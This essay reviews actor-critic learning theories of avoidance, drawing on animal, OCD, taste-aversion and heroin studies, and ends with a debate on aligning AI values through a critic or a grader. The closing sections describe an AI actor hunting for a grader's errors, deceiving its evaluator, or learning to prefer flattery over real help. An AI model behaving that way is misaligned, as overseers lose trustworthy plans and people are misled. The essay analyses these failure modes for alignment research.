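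The two accounts predict much of the same visible behaviour, including a calm subject who goes on avoiding, but they differ about what that subject would expect if it didn't act. A V critic forecasts what will happen under the current policy, which is to avoid, so its estimate for the signal fades to zero. A Q critic could at the same time score avoiding at 0 and doing nothing at −10. A dog with that Q critic jumps because jumping has the higher score. Its action agrees with its critic, although the critic's information is out of date.

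The lamp experiment supports the rival view on this point. When the button first vanished, danger ratings for blue rose sharply, and in the first experiment they were about as high as before anyone had a button. People still believed that blue meant shock after eight trials of calmly clicking the button. So someone who avoids calmly may still expect harm. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism* (2024) reports that people's defensive reactions lasted through long avoidance training, which also suggests that fear fades less than the simple model implies.

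The rival account has less support when avoidance has a realistic drawback. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, used the platform task and found that rats that could avoid during training lost their fear about as well as rats that could not, whether or not the platform was available during extinction. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* let people choose how much to avoid, with a drawback to avoiding, and did not find that avoidance protected their fear from extinction. It offers several possible reasons, including that participants who avoided only partly never had their expectations thoroughly violated.

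Avoidance may also create expectations of harm. In the last phase of the lamp experiments, people rated blue as more dangerous than they had at the end of extinction, though no one had received a shock since. In between, there had been only four trials, in which people could click again. Perhaps they took their own clicking as a sign that there was something to avoid. In one of the experiments, people given the longer extinction phase did not show this rise. If this interpretation is right, a preference left over from old feedback can make a person's expectation match it again, and an experimenter who measured both later would find that they agreed.

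### Taking the electrodes off

Experimenters can rule out the expectation of shock by removing the source of shock in front of the participant. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that did this with 25 healthy controls and 25 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which involves strong urges to repeat actions, often to prevent an imagined harm. Participants wore an electrode on each wrist, and each wrist had its own warning signal. Pressing a pedal with the corresponding foot cancelled the shock. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode, so that one of the two responses no longer did anything, and counted how often people still made it.

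According to *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, a person in this test who acts on the value of the outcome will respond only to the signal that still threatens a shock, while someone who keeps pressing for the harmless one is acting from habit. Those extra presses take a little effort, because the person has to keep an outdated rule in mind and carry it out. After three training trials per signal, patients and controls did equally well. After 30 more, the patients made more of the unnecessary responses. Gillan, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2015), in *Functional neuroimaging of avoidance habits in OCD*, repeated the result with 37 patients and 33 controls in a brain scanner.

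This is the best human evidence of avoidance that outlasts a reason for it, because participants could see that the wire was off. Gillan and colleagues also concluded that the fearful beliefs in OCD may be a consequence of compulsive acts and not their cause, which fits the rise in danger ratings after renewed clicking. But it is still unclear why the patients persist. In the scanner, those who formed habits had unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that researchers usually connect with choosing actions for their outcomes. The patients may therefore have had an ordinary preference for pressing and trouble overriding it. The pressing might also conflict only with what the person knows, and not with a critic that learns only from experience. Such a critic would keep its old score for the signal until enough harmless trials had passed, even if the person already knew that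 the electrode was off.

If habits come from practice, longer training should produce them in healthy people, as it does in rats. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, found no such effect in five experiments. Two used the electrode task, one with shocks and the other with loud noises, and long training did not make people respond more to a threat that was no longer present. Another used a task that measures slips of action, and the last two tried to reproduce the only published demonstration in people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in several laboratories, in *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans*, and also found no general effect of longer training.

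These failures count against a simple reading of Maia's model for people, in which practice alone builds a preference that takes over behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the preference doesn't exist. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had people practise for several days which key to press for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. With enough time to respond, people pressed the right keys. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old ones. Short practice did not have that effect. The old preference was still there, but given enough time, people corrected it before they pressed a key. An electrode task that gives a healthy person several seconds to respond would not reveal it.

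### Avoidance that stops anyone finding out

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this remark. They showed that ordinary learning can make people and firms seem averse to risk and novelty even when they have no aversion to risk. Others usually attribute this pattern to character or culture.

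In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2020), Denrell explains that a learner that pursues what it rates highly and avoids what it rates poorly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose one option always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that both are worth 0 on average. A learner with an initial estimate of 0 tries the risky option, moves its estimate halfway to each new result, and continues as long as the estimate is above 0. If the first result is −1, the estimate drops to −0.5 and the learner never returns. If it wins first, its estimate rises to 0.5, and a loss then brings it to −0.25. A loss brings the estimate below 0 after any number of wins, so every learner ends up underestimating the risky option and avoiding it, after two tries on average.

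Raising each payoff by 0.2 makes the risky option the better one, but half of all learners still give it up after one try. Denrell's later paper extends the argument to learners that choose a disfavoured option less often but don't avoid it completely. Their smaller samples of that option are enough to bias their beliefs.

This kind of avoidance can arise without any conflict between an actor and a critic. The learner acts on a wrong estimate, so the actor and critic agree, and the mistake would show up only if someone made the learner try the option again. So when a person avoids something that would in fact please them, the reason may be a low estimate that nobody has corrected or a preference that no longer matches the estimate, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone. If the person, when asked, says they expect to enjoy it but still stays away, the hot stove effect isn't the explanation.

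### Aversions that survive knowing better

Some aversions persist even when the person knows they rest on a mistake. In 1972 the psychologist Martin Seligman described eating a steak with sauce béarnaise a few hours before he fell ill with stomach flu. He knew the sauce had not made him ill, since his wife had eaten the same meal and stayed well, but it tasted horrible to him afterwards.

Ilene Bernstein tested this in *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy* (1978). She gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before a drug treatment that causes nausea, and later offered them a choice between that ice cream and a game. Only 21% chose the ice cream, compared with 67% and 73% in two control groups, which had been given either the ice cream without such a drug or the drug without the ice cream. Adult patients, who know that the drugs make them sick, formed similar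 aversions in a later study.

The taste case is a poor example of an actor departing from its critic, though it is often the first that people think of. The sauce disgusted Seligman, so his avoidance matched his feeling, and only his belief about the cause of his illness conflicted with them. The error was in assigning blame, as when the robot's failed search was blamed for a faulty charger.

Pelchat, Grill and colleagues (1983) paired a taste with nausea in some rats and with a shock in others. Both groups learned to drink less of the liquid. The rats that had been ill gaped when it touched their tongues, as rats do with a bitter taste, but the rats that had been shocked did not. The shocked rats were avoiding a taste they apparently still liked, though presumably they also expected a shock. Without that expectation, they would be acting against what they now feel or expect, but no one has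 cleanly removed it.

Something similar may hold for moral aversions. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, asked people to act out violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, and told them that it was pretence and would hurt nobody. Participants' blood vessels constricted more when they acted out the violence than when they watched someone else do so or did harmless actions that took as much effort. This constriction is a sign of stress. Concern for a victim can't explain the difference, since there was no victim and watching had less effect than doing.

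Cushman argues in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) that people evaluate some actions by type and not by their likely results in the case at hand. People associate pointing a gun at a face with terrible results, through experience or through stories and warnings, so the action keeps its bad value even when the gun is fake and those results are impossible. In reinforcement learning terms, that value is a stored Q score for the action, and it disagrees with a forecast that takes the fake gun into account.

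A bare preference in the actor against such actions would make a person reluctant, but it wouldn't obviously constrict their blood vessels. The constriction suggests that something in the person was still rating the action as bad at that moment. The participants did pull the trigger, so the study shows distress during an action and provides little evidence about avoidance. On Cushman's reading, the conflict is between two evaluations, one by habit and one by foresight, and the actor has little role in it.

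Inborn responses can also make an animal act against its own reward. Dayan et al. (2006) discuss an experiment in which a lit key told pigeons that food was coming, and the birds lost the food on any trial in which they pecked the key. Pigeons naturally peck at things that signal food, and losing the food reduced the pecking but did not stop it. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, describe squirrel monkeys that responded to a shock by pulling at the leash that held them, although each pull brought the next shock sooner. Such behaviour did not come from past feedback, even though it looks like an actor ignoring its critic.

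### Choosing between things learned apart

In the four-button example, the actor went wrong when two buttons from different pairs appeared together. In *Negative Symptoms and the Failure to Represent the Expected Reward Value of Actions*, Gold, Waltz and colleagues (2012) gave such a test to 47 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 28 healthy volunteers. The subjects first learned about pairs of pictures. In some pairs, one picture usually won money and the other usually won nothing. In the rest, one usually lost money and the other usually avoided the loss. The subjects then chose between pictures from different pairs, without feedback.

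The revealing choice is between a picture that usually wins money and one that usually avoids a loss. Suppose each win or loss is 5 cents, and the better picture in each pair gets the better result nine times in ten. On average, the usual winner then earns 4.5 cents per choice and the loss-avoider loses half a cent. Choosing at random within pairs earns an average of 2.5 cents from the winning pair and loses 2.5 cents from the losing pair, so each better picture is 2 cents above its pair's average. An actor trained on those differences would learn an equally strong preference for both.

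Healthy volunteers preferred the winner, as people who track the actual amounts should. Patients with severe negative symptoms, such as a lack of motivation, showed this preference much less. Gold and colleagues fitted a model that mixed an actor-critic learner with one that stores action values, and these patients behaved more like the actor-critic learner. So the healthy brain seems to use both kinds of learning, and illness can shift the balance. However, the patients were mostly indifferent between the two options and did not prefer the worse one.

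Healthy people can choose the worse of two options. In *Learning Relative Values in the Striatum Induces Violations of Normative Decision Making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) taught people about options in pairs, then had them choose between options in new combinations. Their choices did not fit a standard learner that stores each option's own payoff, but did fit one that stores how good an option is relative to its old partner. Activity in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, tracked this relative value.

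Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) repeated the finding on a much larger scale in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, with eight experiments of 100 people each. In one pair of options, one had a 75% chance of paying 10 points and the other a 25% chance, so they were worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average. Another pair paid 1 point with the same chances, so its options were worth 0.75 and 0.25. When the experimenters later offered the option worth 2.5 against the one worth 0.75, people more often took the one worth 0.75. They had learned that option as the better of its pair and the 2.5-point option as the worse of its own. Making the original learning easier, for example by showing what the rejected option would have paid, made the later mistakes more common.

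An actor-critic learner would make this mistake for the reason given in the button example, but other learners would make it too. Bavard and colleagues explain it by range adaptation, in which the brain rescales each reward to the range of rewards on offer before learning from it, so that 1 point feels as good in a poor pair as 10 points does in a rich one. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic Rewards Explain Context-Sensitive Valuation in Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed several of these datasets and argue that people reward themselves for picking the right option, however large or small its reward. In both explanations the stored values are relative, so a person who picks the option worth 0.75 would be following their own evaluation, and the choice would be wrong only by the experimenter's calculation.

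One could tell these explanations apart by asking people which pair they would rather play. A V critic estimates the value of each pair, so it would rate the rich pair higher whatever the actor prefers between single pictures. A learner that rescales everything before storing it would value the two pairs about equally. If people correctly chose the rich pair and then took the worse option from a mixed pair, that would show their actor's preferences conflicting with their critic's estimates.

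### Does the brain learn actions apart from values?

Maia's account depends on the brain storing preferences for actions separately from expectations of reward or harm. The most direct support for this in animals comes from drug experiments. Dopamine is a chemical messenger whose brief bursts resemble the critic error in many experiments, and D2 receptors are one family of dopamine receptors. Lloyd and Dayan review evidence that animals can still learn that a signal predicts a shock when their D2 receptors are blocked, but are worse at learning the response that would prevent it. They also describe an experiment in which dopamine in part of the striatum rose when rats avoided a shock and fell when they failed, as one would expect of an error that reinforces avoidance.

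Lloyd and Dayan also list factors that such models leave out. Animals have inborn defences, and blocking D2 receptors seems to make rats more likely to freeze. A rat that freezes can't jump, whatever its actor has learned, so some of the apparent damage to learning may be damage to performance. Whether the animal thinks it can control the threat also matters a great deal in experiments, but has no settled place in actor-critic models.

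In one of the mouse studies they cite, experimenters stimulated one of two sets of cells in the striatum whenever a mouse touched a particular sensor. Stimulating one set made the mouse touch the sensor more, and this preference lasted after the stimulation stopped. Stimulating the other set made it touch the sensor less, but that effect vanished quickly. If this holds more widely, an actor may keep a learned action, like the dogs' jumping, much longer than a learned reluctance.

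Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update Rather than Value Prediction*, scanned people's brains as they chose repeatedly between two options and saw after each choice what both had paid. A learner that keeps a separate value for each option should compare each payoff with what it expected from that option. A learner that trains a preference between them needs only the difference between the two payoffs. Activity in the striatum fit the preference learner, rising with the payoff people got and falling with the one they missed, regardless of what they had expected. This signal isn't quite the critic's error in an actor-critic model, because that error subtracts an expected payoff, and here the missed payoff seems to have been subtracted instead.

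Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) designed a task to separate two prediction errors that are usually confounded. One is the difference between an outcome and the value of the situation, which an actor-critic learner uses, and the other is the difference between the outcome and the value of the chosen action. They found evidence of both in the dopamine regions and the striatum. This agrees with Gold and colleagues' mixture of two learners, but it means that we can't use a scan to attribute all of a person's behaviour to an actor.

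In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Adapts the Rate of Learning from Action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) gave mice a drop of liquid shortly after a tone and recorded their dopamine and movements from the first trial onwards. Differences between mice in their first dopamine responses to the reward predicted how their behaviour developed, but not how strongly the tone came to trigger dopamine, which is the usual sign that an animal has learned the tone's value. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine at natural levels, the effects were those of a signal that sets how fast the animal learns an action. That signal corresponds to the step size α in the actor's update rule, not the error δ.

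If that is right, these mice learned what to do without first learning the value of the tone, and a critic in Maia's sense played little part. A preference learned that way would be even less likely to follow a later change in expectations. But the mice were learning to collect a reward over a few days. Coddington and colleagues did not test whether dopamine plays the same role when an animal learns to escape a shock, or keeps escaping after the shocks have ended.

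## Why do people avoid a drug that would feel good?

The dogs and patients in the previous section mostly avoided things that had hurt them. But most people who refuse heroin have never taken it, and many believe it would feel wonderful. In 2023 this example started an online argument about whether a person's values are the output of a critic.

### The argument over heroin

Seth Herd, who builds computer models of the brain, suggested in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) that a human value may be almost exactly what "value" means in reinforcement learning (RL), an estimate of discounted future reward. He thinks this extends to abstractions, so that when people say they value freedom, the idea of freedom triggers dopamine, much as a light does in a mouse that has learned that food follows the light. He admits that the best evidence comes from animals making short forecasts,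 such as expecting a food pellet three seconds after a light comes on. He is interested partly because a critic might be a convenient place to set an AI system's goals.

A commenter objected that heroin would excite their reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. They meant that they had learned to avoid heroin from "how the critic has acted so far in my life", and that this learning had generalised in a way that contradicts how the critic would respond if they tried the drug. Herd took the objection to be about instinct, like blinking when something flies at your eye. Someone who studied only the commenter's reward circuitry would learn that it would strongly reward taking heroin, but not that the commenter doesn't want to take it.

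Herd accepted much of this. The actor controls a lot of behaviour, but the critic trained it, so he considers the critic to be in charge apart from errors of generalisation. He also thinks the critic contributes to the refusal. A person considering heroin pictures the life that follows, stealing and scrounging for the next dose like the characters in *Trainspotting*, and the critic gives that picture a very low score. If the consequences never came to mind, he says, the decision would depend on the critic's prediction that heroin will be awesome.

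### Which critic would be excited?

The commenter used "the critic" and "my reward circuitry" interchangeably. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose theory of the brain Herd draws on, distinguishes them in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He describes a person's value function as the product of a lifetime of updates, which trace back to a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

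The reward function would probably respond to heroin. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes the brain's own opioids as natural versions of heroin that amplify pleasure. But before a person has tried heroin, their critic can only estimate its value from similar things and from what the person has heard. For most people, that estimate is probably low.

Suppose the critic scores taking heroin at −5 and refusing it at 0, and that a dose would bring a reward of 10. The person refuses, so the actor and the present critic agree. If the person took the drug, the critic's error would be 10 − (−5) = +15, and repeated doses would pull its score up towards 10. The commenter's claim is therefore about a later critic that has learned from the drug. Refusing still counts as a disagreement with that later critic under the definition in the first section, but this is compatible with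 Herd's claim that the present critic scores refusing higher.

The later critic may not favour heroin for long either, because the return from a dose includes later losses as well as the immediate reward of 10. Suppose a dose can also start a decline that lowers reward by 2 points a day from the next day onwards. At a daily discount rate of 0.9, the decline is worth −18, so a dose breaks even if the chance of decline is 56%. At a rate of 0.99, the decline is worth −198, and the break-even chance is only 5%. For someone who cares a lot about next year, a fully informed critic could therefore score the dose below refusing, even if it felt very good. A critic that has learned from the early doses but not yet from the decline would favour heroin.

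### How good is a first dose?

Heroin had mixed effects on healthy volunteers in early experiments, although both sides of the argument assumed it would feel extremely good. Eddy (1953) describes an experiment in which Louis Lasagna and Henry Beecher injected 2 mg of heroin under the skin of nine people. Two had slightly pleasant reactions, though one of them then felt depressed, and a third person found it definitely unpleasant. The rest mainly complained of fogginess and trouble concentrating, which they considered neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The same people mostly felt groggy on 10 mg of morphine. Maurice Seevers and Carl Pfeiffer got a more favourable result from eight volunteers, who had pleasant reactions more often on 1 or 2 mg of heroin than on 8 or 10 mg of morphine.

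These doses were small compared with those in an addiction study that Eddy also describes, where each injection contained 15 to 45 mg. He attributes the drug's popularity with addicts partly to the rapid, intense reaction they get from injecting it into a vein. The volunteers who were injected under the skin would not have had this reaction.

Studies have found conflicting memories of first use. In *Substance use disorder risk assessment*, 63.7% of people in treatment for opioid addiction remembered euphoria the first time they took an opioid, compared with 9.8% of a comparison group. But *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* reports that 64% of a group of dependent users remembered their first use as uncomfortable. The two studies asked different questions about different drugs, and people who have become addicted may misremember how it began. Still, the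 second result suggests that people can become dependent without enjoying their first dose.

People with a history of opioid use respond more consistently. *Revisiting dezocine for opioid use disorder* reviews research on an opioid painkiller and reports that these people universally liked it. Volunteers with limited experience of opioids liked it too, but they also felt more uneasy as the dose rose. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991), five people who had once injected heroin could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. Four kept pressing for 3.75 mg of morphine, well under half the dose that had mostly made Lasagna and Beecher's volunteers groggy. These studies don't show whether past use changed how people respond to opioids or whether people who respond strongly are the ones who continue.

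Pleasure ratings are also only a rough guide to the reward signal that trains an actor. A drug could reinforce the act of taking it without feeling especially good, which would help explain why the users whose first use was uncomfortable carried on. Friends and easy supply could also explain this.

The studies of dependent users don't show how likely a first dose is to lead to dependence. In the gene study, 379 of 394 people became dependent within 360 days of first use, but the researchers had recruited only people who became dependent. Estimating the risk would require data on everyone who tried the drug, including those who took it twice and lost interest. However, the risk people believe they face matters more than the true risk in explaining why they refuse.

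### Three explanations of the refusal

The commenter's explanation is that the policy generalises. Someone with no feedback about heroin has still had plenty of feedback about similar things. Their parents took away unknown pills, needles hurt, and they were praised for turning down dubious offers. If the actor attaches a preference to each of these features, the preferences add up when someone offers heroin. The refusal should then depend on surface details. A pill from a friend has fewer of these features than a needle from a stranger, so the person should resist it less, even if they believe both are equally dangerous.

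Herd attributes the avoidance to foresight, and Byrnes's theory gives a more detailed version of this explanation. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes describes a "Thought Generator", roughly the cortex, which combines the actor with a model of the world. According to Herd, Byrnes also has a "thought assessor" that does roughly the job of a critic. On this account, the critic scores the whole course of events that a person imagines following from heroin. The thought of taking heroin and feeling wonderful might score well, but adding the loss of a job and a family makes the whole thought score badly, so the person refuses. The actor and critic do not conflict here, and the person can sincerely believe that the drug would feel good.

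The remaining explanation is that people absorb values from one another. A reader of Byrnes's *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggested that people learn their values partly through social pressure and partly through reasoning, and that these values sometimes become fixed. Byrnes replied that his own model is a simpler variation on actor-critic learning. Under Herd's post, another commenter favoured the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that social motives supply the fixed values behind most open-ended human behaviour. Herd thinks an inborn reward for approval probably exists, though approval might also gain its value by predicting food and shelter. Either way, someone who grows up among people who despise heroin may come to rate taking it as bad in itself.

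This last explanation is about where the feedback came from, while the other two are about what happens when a person refuses the drug. Social disapproval could have trained the actor, the critic or both, so a mixture of the explanations is likely. They still predict different things in some situations.

| Situation | Generalised policy | Foresight | Absorbed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes all the harmful consequences, and the person believes it | Keeps refusing until new feedback weakens the habit | Wants the drug almost at once | Keeps refusing, at least while people they respect disapprove |
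| Someone gives the person the drug secretly and tells them later | Refuses the next open offer as before | Refuses, unless the experience changes the forecast | Refuses, probably with disgust |
| The person has no time to think | Refuses as usual | More likely to accept | Refuses as usual |

The most informative test would be to make heroin harmless and see whether people still avoided it, but nobody can do that. The closest parallels in the previous section are the dogs that kept jumping after their fear had faded, and the volunteers whose blood vessels constricted when they fired a gun they knew was fake. Both suggest that some reluctance would remain even if people were guaranteed that the drug was safe. Neither shows how much, because a dog can't be told it is safe and the volunteers did pull the trigger.

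A secret dose is a poor way to distinguish the three explanations, because in all of them the refusal depends on the person knowing what the substance is. If someone put heroin in a person's tea, the pleasure would reinforce drinking the tea. The person might want more of the tea while still refusing anything called heroin. A secret dose would show how the reward function responds without the warnings.

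An early medical use of heroin came fairly close to this test. Eddy reports that a doctor named Strube gave heroin pills of 5 or 10 mg to 50 patients with respiratory disorders, soon after the drug came into use in 1898. The patients liked the pills and kept taking them after he had stopped prescribing them or switched the patients to codeine. They presumably thought of heroin as a cough medicine and had learned nothing against it. So people today seem to refuse heroin because of what they have learned about it, not because taking it by mouth is unpleasant.

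### What changes after the first use

If a person doesn't foresee that the drug will ruin them, a single dose can reverse a strong preference against it, much as the ten cans on the shortcut did for the robot. With the same numbers, one dose raises the chance of taking the drug at the next opportunity from about one in 1,100 to 73%.

Foresight delays this, but not necessarily for long. Suppose a dose still brings 10, an ordinary day stays at 0, and stories about addicts have led the critic to score the day after using at −15. With a discount rate of 0.9, the error for the first dose is 10 − 13.5 = −3.5, so the policy becomes less likely to take the drug again even though the dose felt good. If nothing bad happens the next day, the error is +15, and with a critic step size of 0.1 the estimate for the day after using rises to −13.5. After three uneventful doses it is −10.9, and the fourth dose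 has a slightly positive error. With a step size of 0.5, one uneventful dose raises the estimate to −7.5, and the second dose has an error of +3.25.

A drug's pleasure is immediate and its harm takes months, so the early evidence seems to refute the warnings. Herd's own theory adds to the problem, because he argues that imagined outcomes must give weaker signals than real ones, since otherwise people could satisfy themselves by daydreaming. Before the first dose, both the pleasure and the harm are imagined, so both signals are weakened. Afterwards the person remembers real pleasure but still only imagines the harm, so only the signal from the harm is weakened.

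Herd also notes that dopamine responses adjust to recent experience, like the range adaptation in the previous section. If the same holds for drugs, a large reward from heroin would reduce the dopamine response to ordinary pleasures afterwards, even though the pleasures themselves had not changed.

Regular use also makes going without the drug worse. In the addiction study that Eddy describes, two former addicts received heroin four times a day, and by the sixth day they had withdrawal symptoms before the next injection was due. If going without is worth −5 and a dose, which has now lost most of its pleasure, is worth only 2, taking the drug is better by 7 points, and both an actor and a critic would favour it. In the gene study, the time from first use to dependence ranged from 5 days to 11 years.

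The commenter argued that if they became an addict, their new liking for heroin would be stored in the actor, not the critic. Herd replied that it would be in both, and that the critic would probably change faster. The arithmetic above supports Herd, because the critic's estimates have to rise before the later doses can reinforce anything. But the commenter's point holds for the reward function. Leaving aside tolerance, the reward function would respond to heroin in much the same way before and after addiction, so studying it alone could not reveal whether a person was addicted.

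Addiction can also produce a clearer conflict between actor and critic than refusing a drug does. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) argues that addicts may keep taking a drug that they know will lose them their families and jobs, even though they neither enjoy it nor expect to. Fear of withdrawal need not explain this, since many relapse long after withdrawal is over. Eddy's two subjects were both eager to start another heroin experiment, though their severe withdrawal symptoms had largely passed within 48 hours. Someone who takes a drug while expecting no pleasure and a great deal of harm looks like an actor that favours what its critic scores low.

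However, Holton and Berridge describe the cause as an unusually intense desire. Finding money and a dealer every day also takes planning, which a stored preference for one action wouldn't produce. If the desire scores plans as the person makes them, it acts partly as a critic, and the conflict would be between that score and the person's forecast.

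## Which part holds the system's values, and which part should be aligned?

Herd asked where human values lie because he wanted to know where to put an AI system's values. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. If values are a critic's scores, designers could try to set those scores directly, but if values lie elsewhere, a well-set critic might have little effect on what the system does.

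### Setting values in the critic

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd imagines a capable system whose critic scores whatever the system is thinking about. The designers can read this score, which indicates how strongly the system will pursue that thing as a goal. They could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then press a button that raises the critic's weights on every concept active at that moment. Plans that seem likely to bring about human flourishing would then score highly. Herd thinks this would be much better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the system has learned from it.

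The proposal works only if the critic's scores control what the system does. In Herd's design, the system predicts the outcome of a plan and the critic scores the prediction, so editing the critic would change the system's plans immediately, but its habits would take longer to change. Herd concedes that when people act out of habit, the critic plays no part until the action is over, and perhaps not even then. In the earlier shortcut example, a robot with a small step size needed about 5,500 updates to switch to a route that its critic already scored near 10.

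It may also be hard to raise the right weights. Suppose the critic multiplies each active concept's activity by a weight and adds the results, and all the weights start at 0. While the system thinks about helping people, the concept of someone benefiting has an activity of 1, and the concept of someone being grateful has an activity of 0.6 because the two usually go together. Pressing the button then raises each concept's weight by five times its activity, to 5 and 3. A plan to repair someone's heating without their knowledge now scores 5. A plan to flatter someone, which benefits nobody but produces gratitude with an activity of 2, scores 6, so the system would choose flattery over the help its designers wanted.

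Herd acknowledges that designers would still have to find or evoke the right concepts and decide what they really want, and that the system's values might shift once it was out of their control. He also calls building such agentic systems a terrible idea, though he thinks people will build them anyway.

A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* doubted that a critic could score abstract ideas without going wrong, because a system rewarded for thinking about freedom could just think about freedom all day. The commenter thought that only a firm link to basic survival needs would prevent this, and that a critic based on social approval could also go wrong, as it does in cults. Herd replied that reality corrects such mistakes. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat is hungry by evening, so the critic lowers its score for daydreaming. This is convincing for hunger,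 which returns every day, but less so for a goal like human flourishing, where it may take years to find out that a plan has failed.

### Values in the actor, or in the concepts

The commenter who raised the heroin example thinks that inspecting the critic would miss what a person values, because the actor stores the effects of that person's history. They also argue that some of the critic's scores are there to guide learning and are not values. Evolution could not build knowledge of how the world works into the critic, so it built a critic that steers the actor towards situations where it can learn something useful. These scores stop mattering once the animal has learned the habits they lead to.

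A designer who wants a robot to fetch cans from the next room might similarly give it a small reward for reaching the doorway. The critic would learn to score the doorway highly. Anyone who read the critic's scores at that stage would conclude that reaching the doorway was the robot's intended goal.

Herd agrees that the early critic only nudges. He thinks it comes to represent adult values after a great deal of learning among the critic, the actor and the person's model of the world. For him, the key question is therefore whether designers can reprogram the critic late enough that the system has a good concept of human flourishing, but early enough that they can still control the system.

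*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) locates human values mostly in a person's verbal model of the world, particularly in the associations between concepts and their links to habits and rewards. Culture and personal history determine which ideas are closely connected, and reinforcement learning attaches good or bad feelings to them. People can also change these associations by talking to themselves, because the brain learns from its own words as well as from outside events.

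A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) made a similar case from history. Hardly anyone objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. Some people now feel strongly about the suffering of distant strangers because they have heard arguments for caring often enough to absorb them. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because inborn drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. He added that moral movements also draw on inborn feelings such as compassion, so nobody campaigns about things that stir no such feeling, such as whether trees have an even number of leaves.

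Neither side of this exchange has experimental evidence for its view of where moral values come from. But if a value's meaning depends on its connections to other concepts, raising the critic's weight on "human flourishing" does not determine what the system will later count as human flourishing.

### Wanting diamonds or wanting high marks

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not try to build an agent that aims to get high scores from a grader. He pointed out that reward changes an actor's weights without necessarily becoming the actor's aim. The CoinRun agent, for example, got reward only for coins but learned to move right.

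Suppose designers want a system that makes diamonds. They train a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor whose only motive is to find the plan with the highest grade. A plan can get a high grade by producing diamonds or by exploiting a mistake in the grader, and the actor has no reason to prefer the diamonds, so it would search for the grader's mistakes. It could do this without tampering with anything. If the grade were Albert Einstein's opinion of the plan after careful thought, the actor would look for plans that mislead Einstein.

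Turner compares this actor with two people, one obsessed with pink diamonds and the other with white. He expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas the actor that wants high grades would not. In another of his examples, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. If the son cares only about whether she would judge him to be working hard, he has a reason to deceive her. If he cares about working hard, he might walk away from friends who are talking about video games. His mother would approve, but he does it because he expects the conversation to distract him in class.

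Turner objects to searching through a vast number of plans for the highest grade, but not to grading an agent during training, or to an agent that thinks of a few plans and chooses the one that seems best. As with a critic's scores, the highest grade tends to be the one with the largest upward error, and an actor that deliberately looked for errors would find larger ones. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that people won't train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader were somewhat smarter. No experiment supports these personal estimates.

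### Can anyone instil the right value?

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that Turner hadn't explained how the boy came to value hard work. Any method of instilling a value uses information from people about what is good, and can go slightly wrong. The boy might end up valuing difficult tasks and take harder and harder courses while his marks got worse. A designer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward a system for showing it to the camera, and so teach the system to want pictures. Or the system might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks and fill the universe with quartz. In Shah's view, errors in instilling a value do the same damage as errors in a grader, because a capable agent will pursue the wrong value just as hard.

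Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He sees a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, so a system that lost one of them might still make diamonds. Shah agreed that small gaps of this kind are harmless, but worried about influences that point at the wrong thing.

Shah and Turner also disagreed about whether an agent with its own values avoids searching for errors. Shah imagined an AI that values diamonds and wants its factories to be more efficient. It finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and has to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. Its search for efficiency is then also a search for weak points in its concept of a diamond. Turner answered that this agent would want to avoid such mistakes, whereas an agent that wants high grades would look for them.

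That difference is real, but as Byrnes pointed out in his reply to Turner, it concerns mistakes by the agent's own standards. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer will think the agent has exploited a loophole, while the agent will think it has found a clever way to make diamonds. The same conflict remains, but it is now between the agent and the programmer instead of inside the agent. Turner later explained that he meant only agents that pursue the grade as their main or only goal.

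Shah also thought that a grader could be much harder to fool than Turner assumed. A grader shown only a DNA sequence can't tell whether releasing it would be dangerous, but one that can also examine the reasoning behind the plan to release it has a better chance. The grader could also reject any plan that would make the agent smarter without improving the grader. No one has built a grader like this for a highly capable agent, so neither Turner's pessimism nor Shah's relative optimism has been tested.

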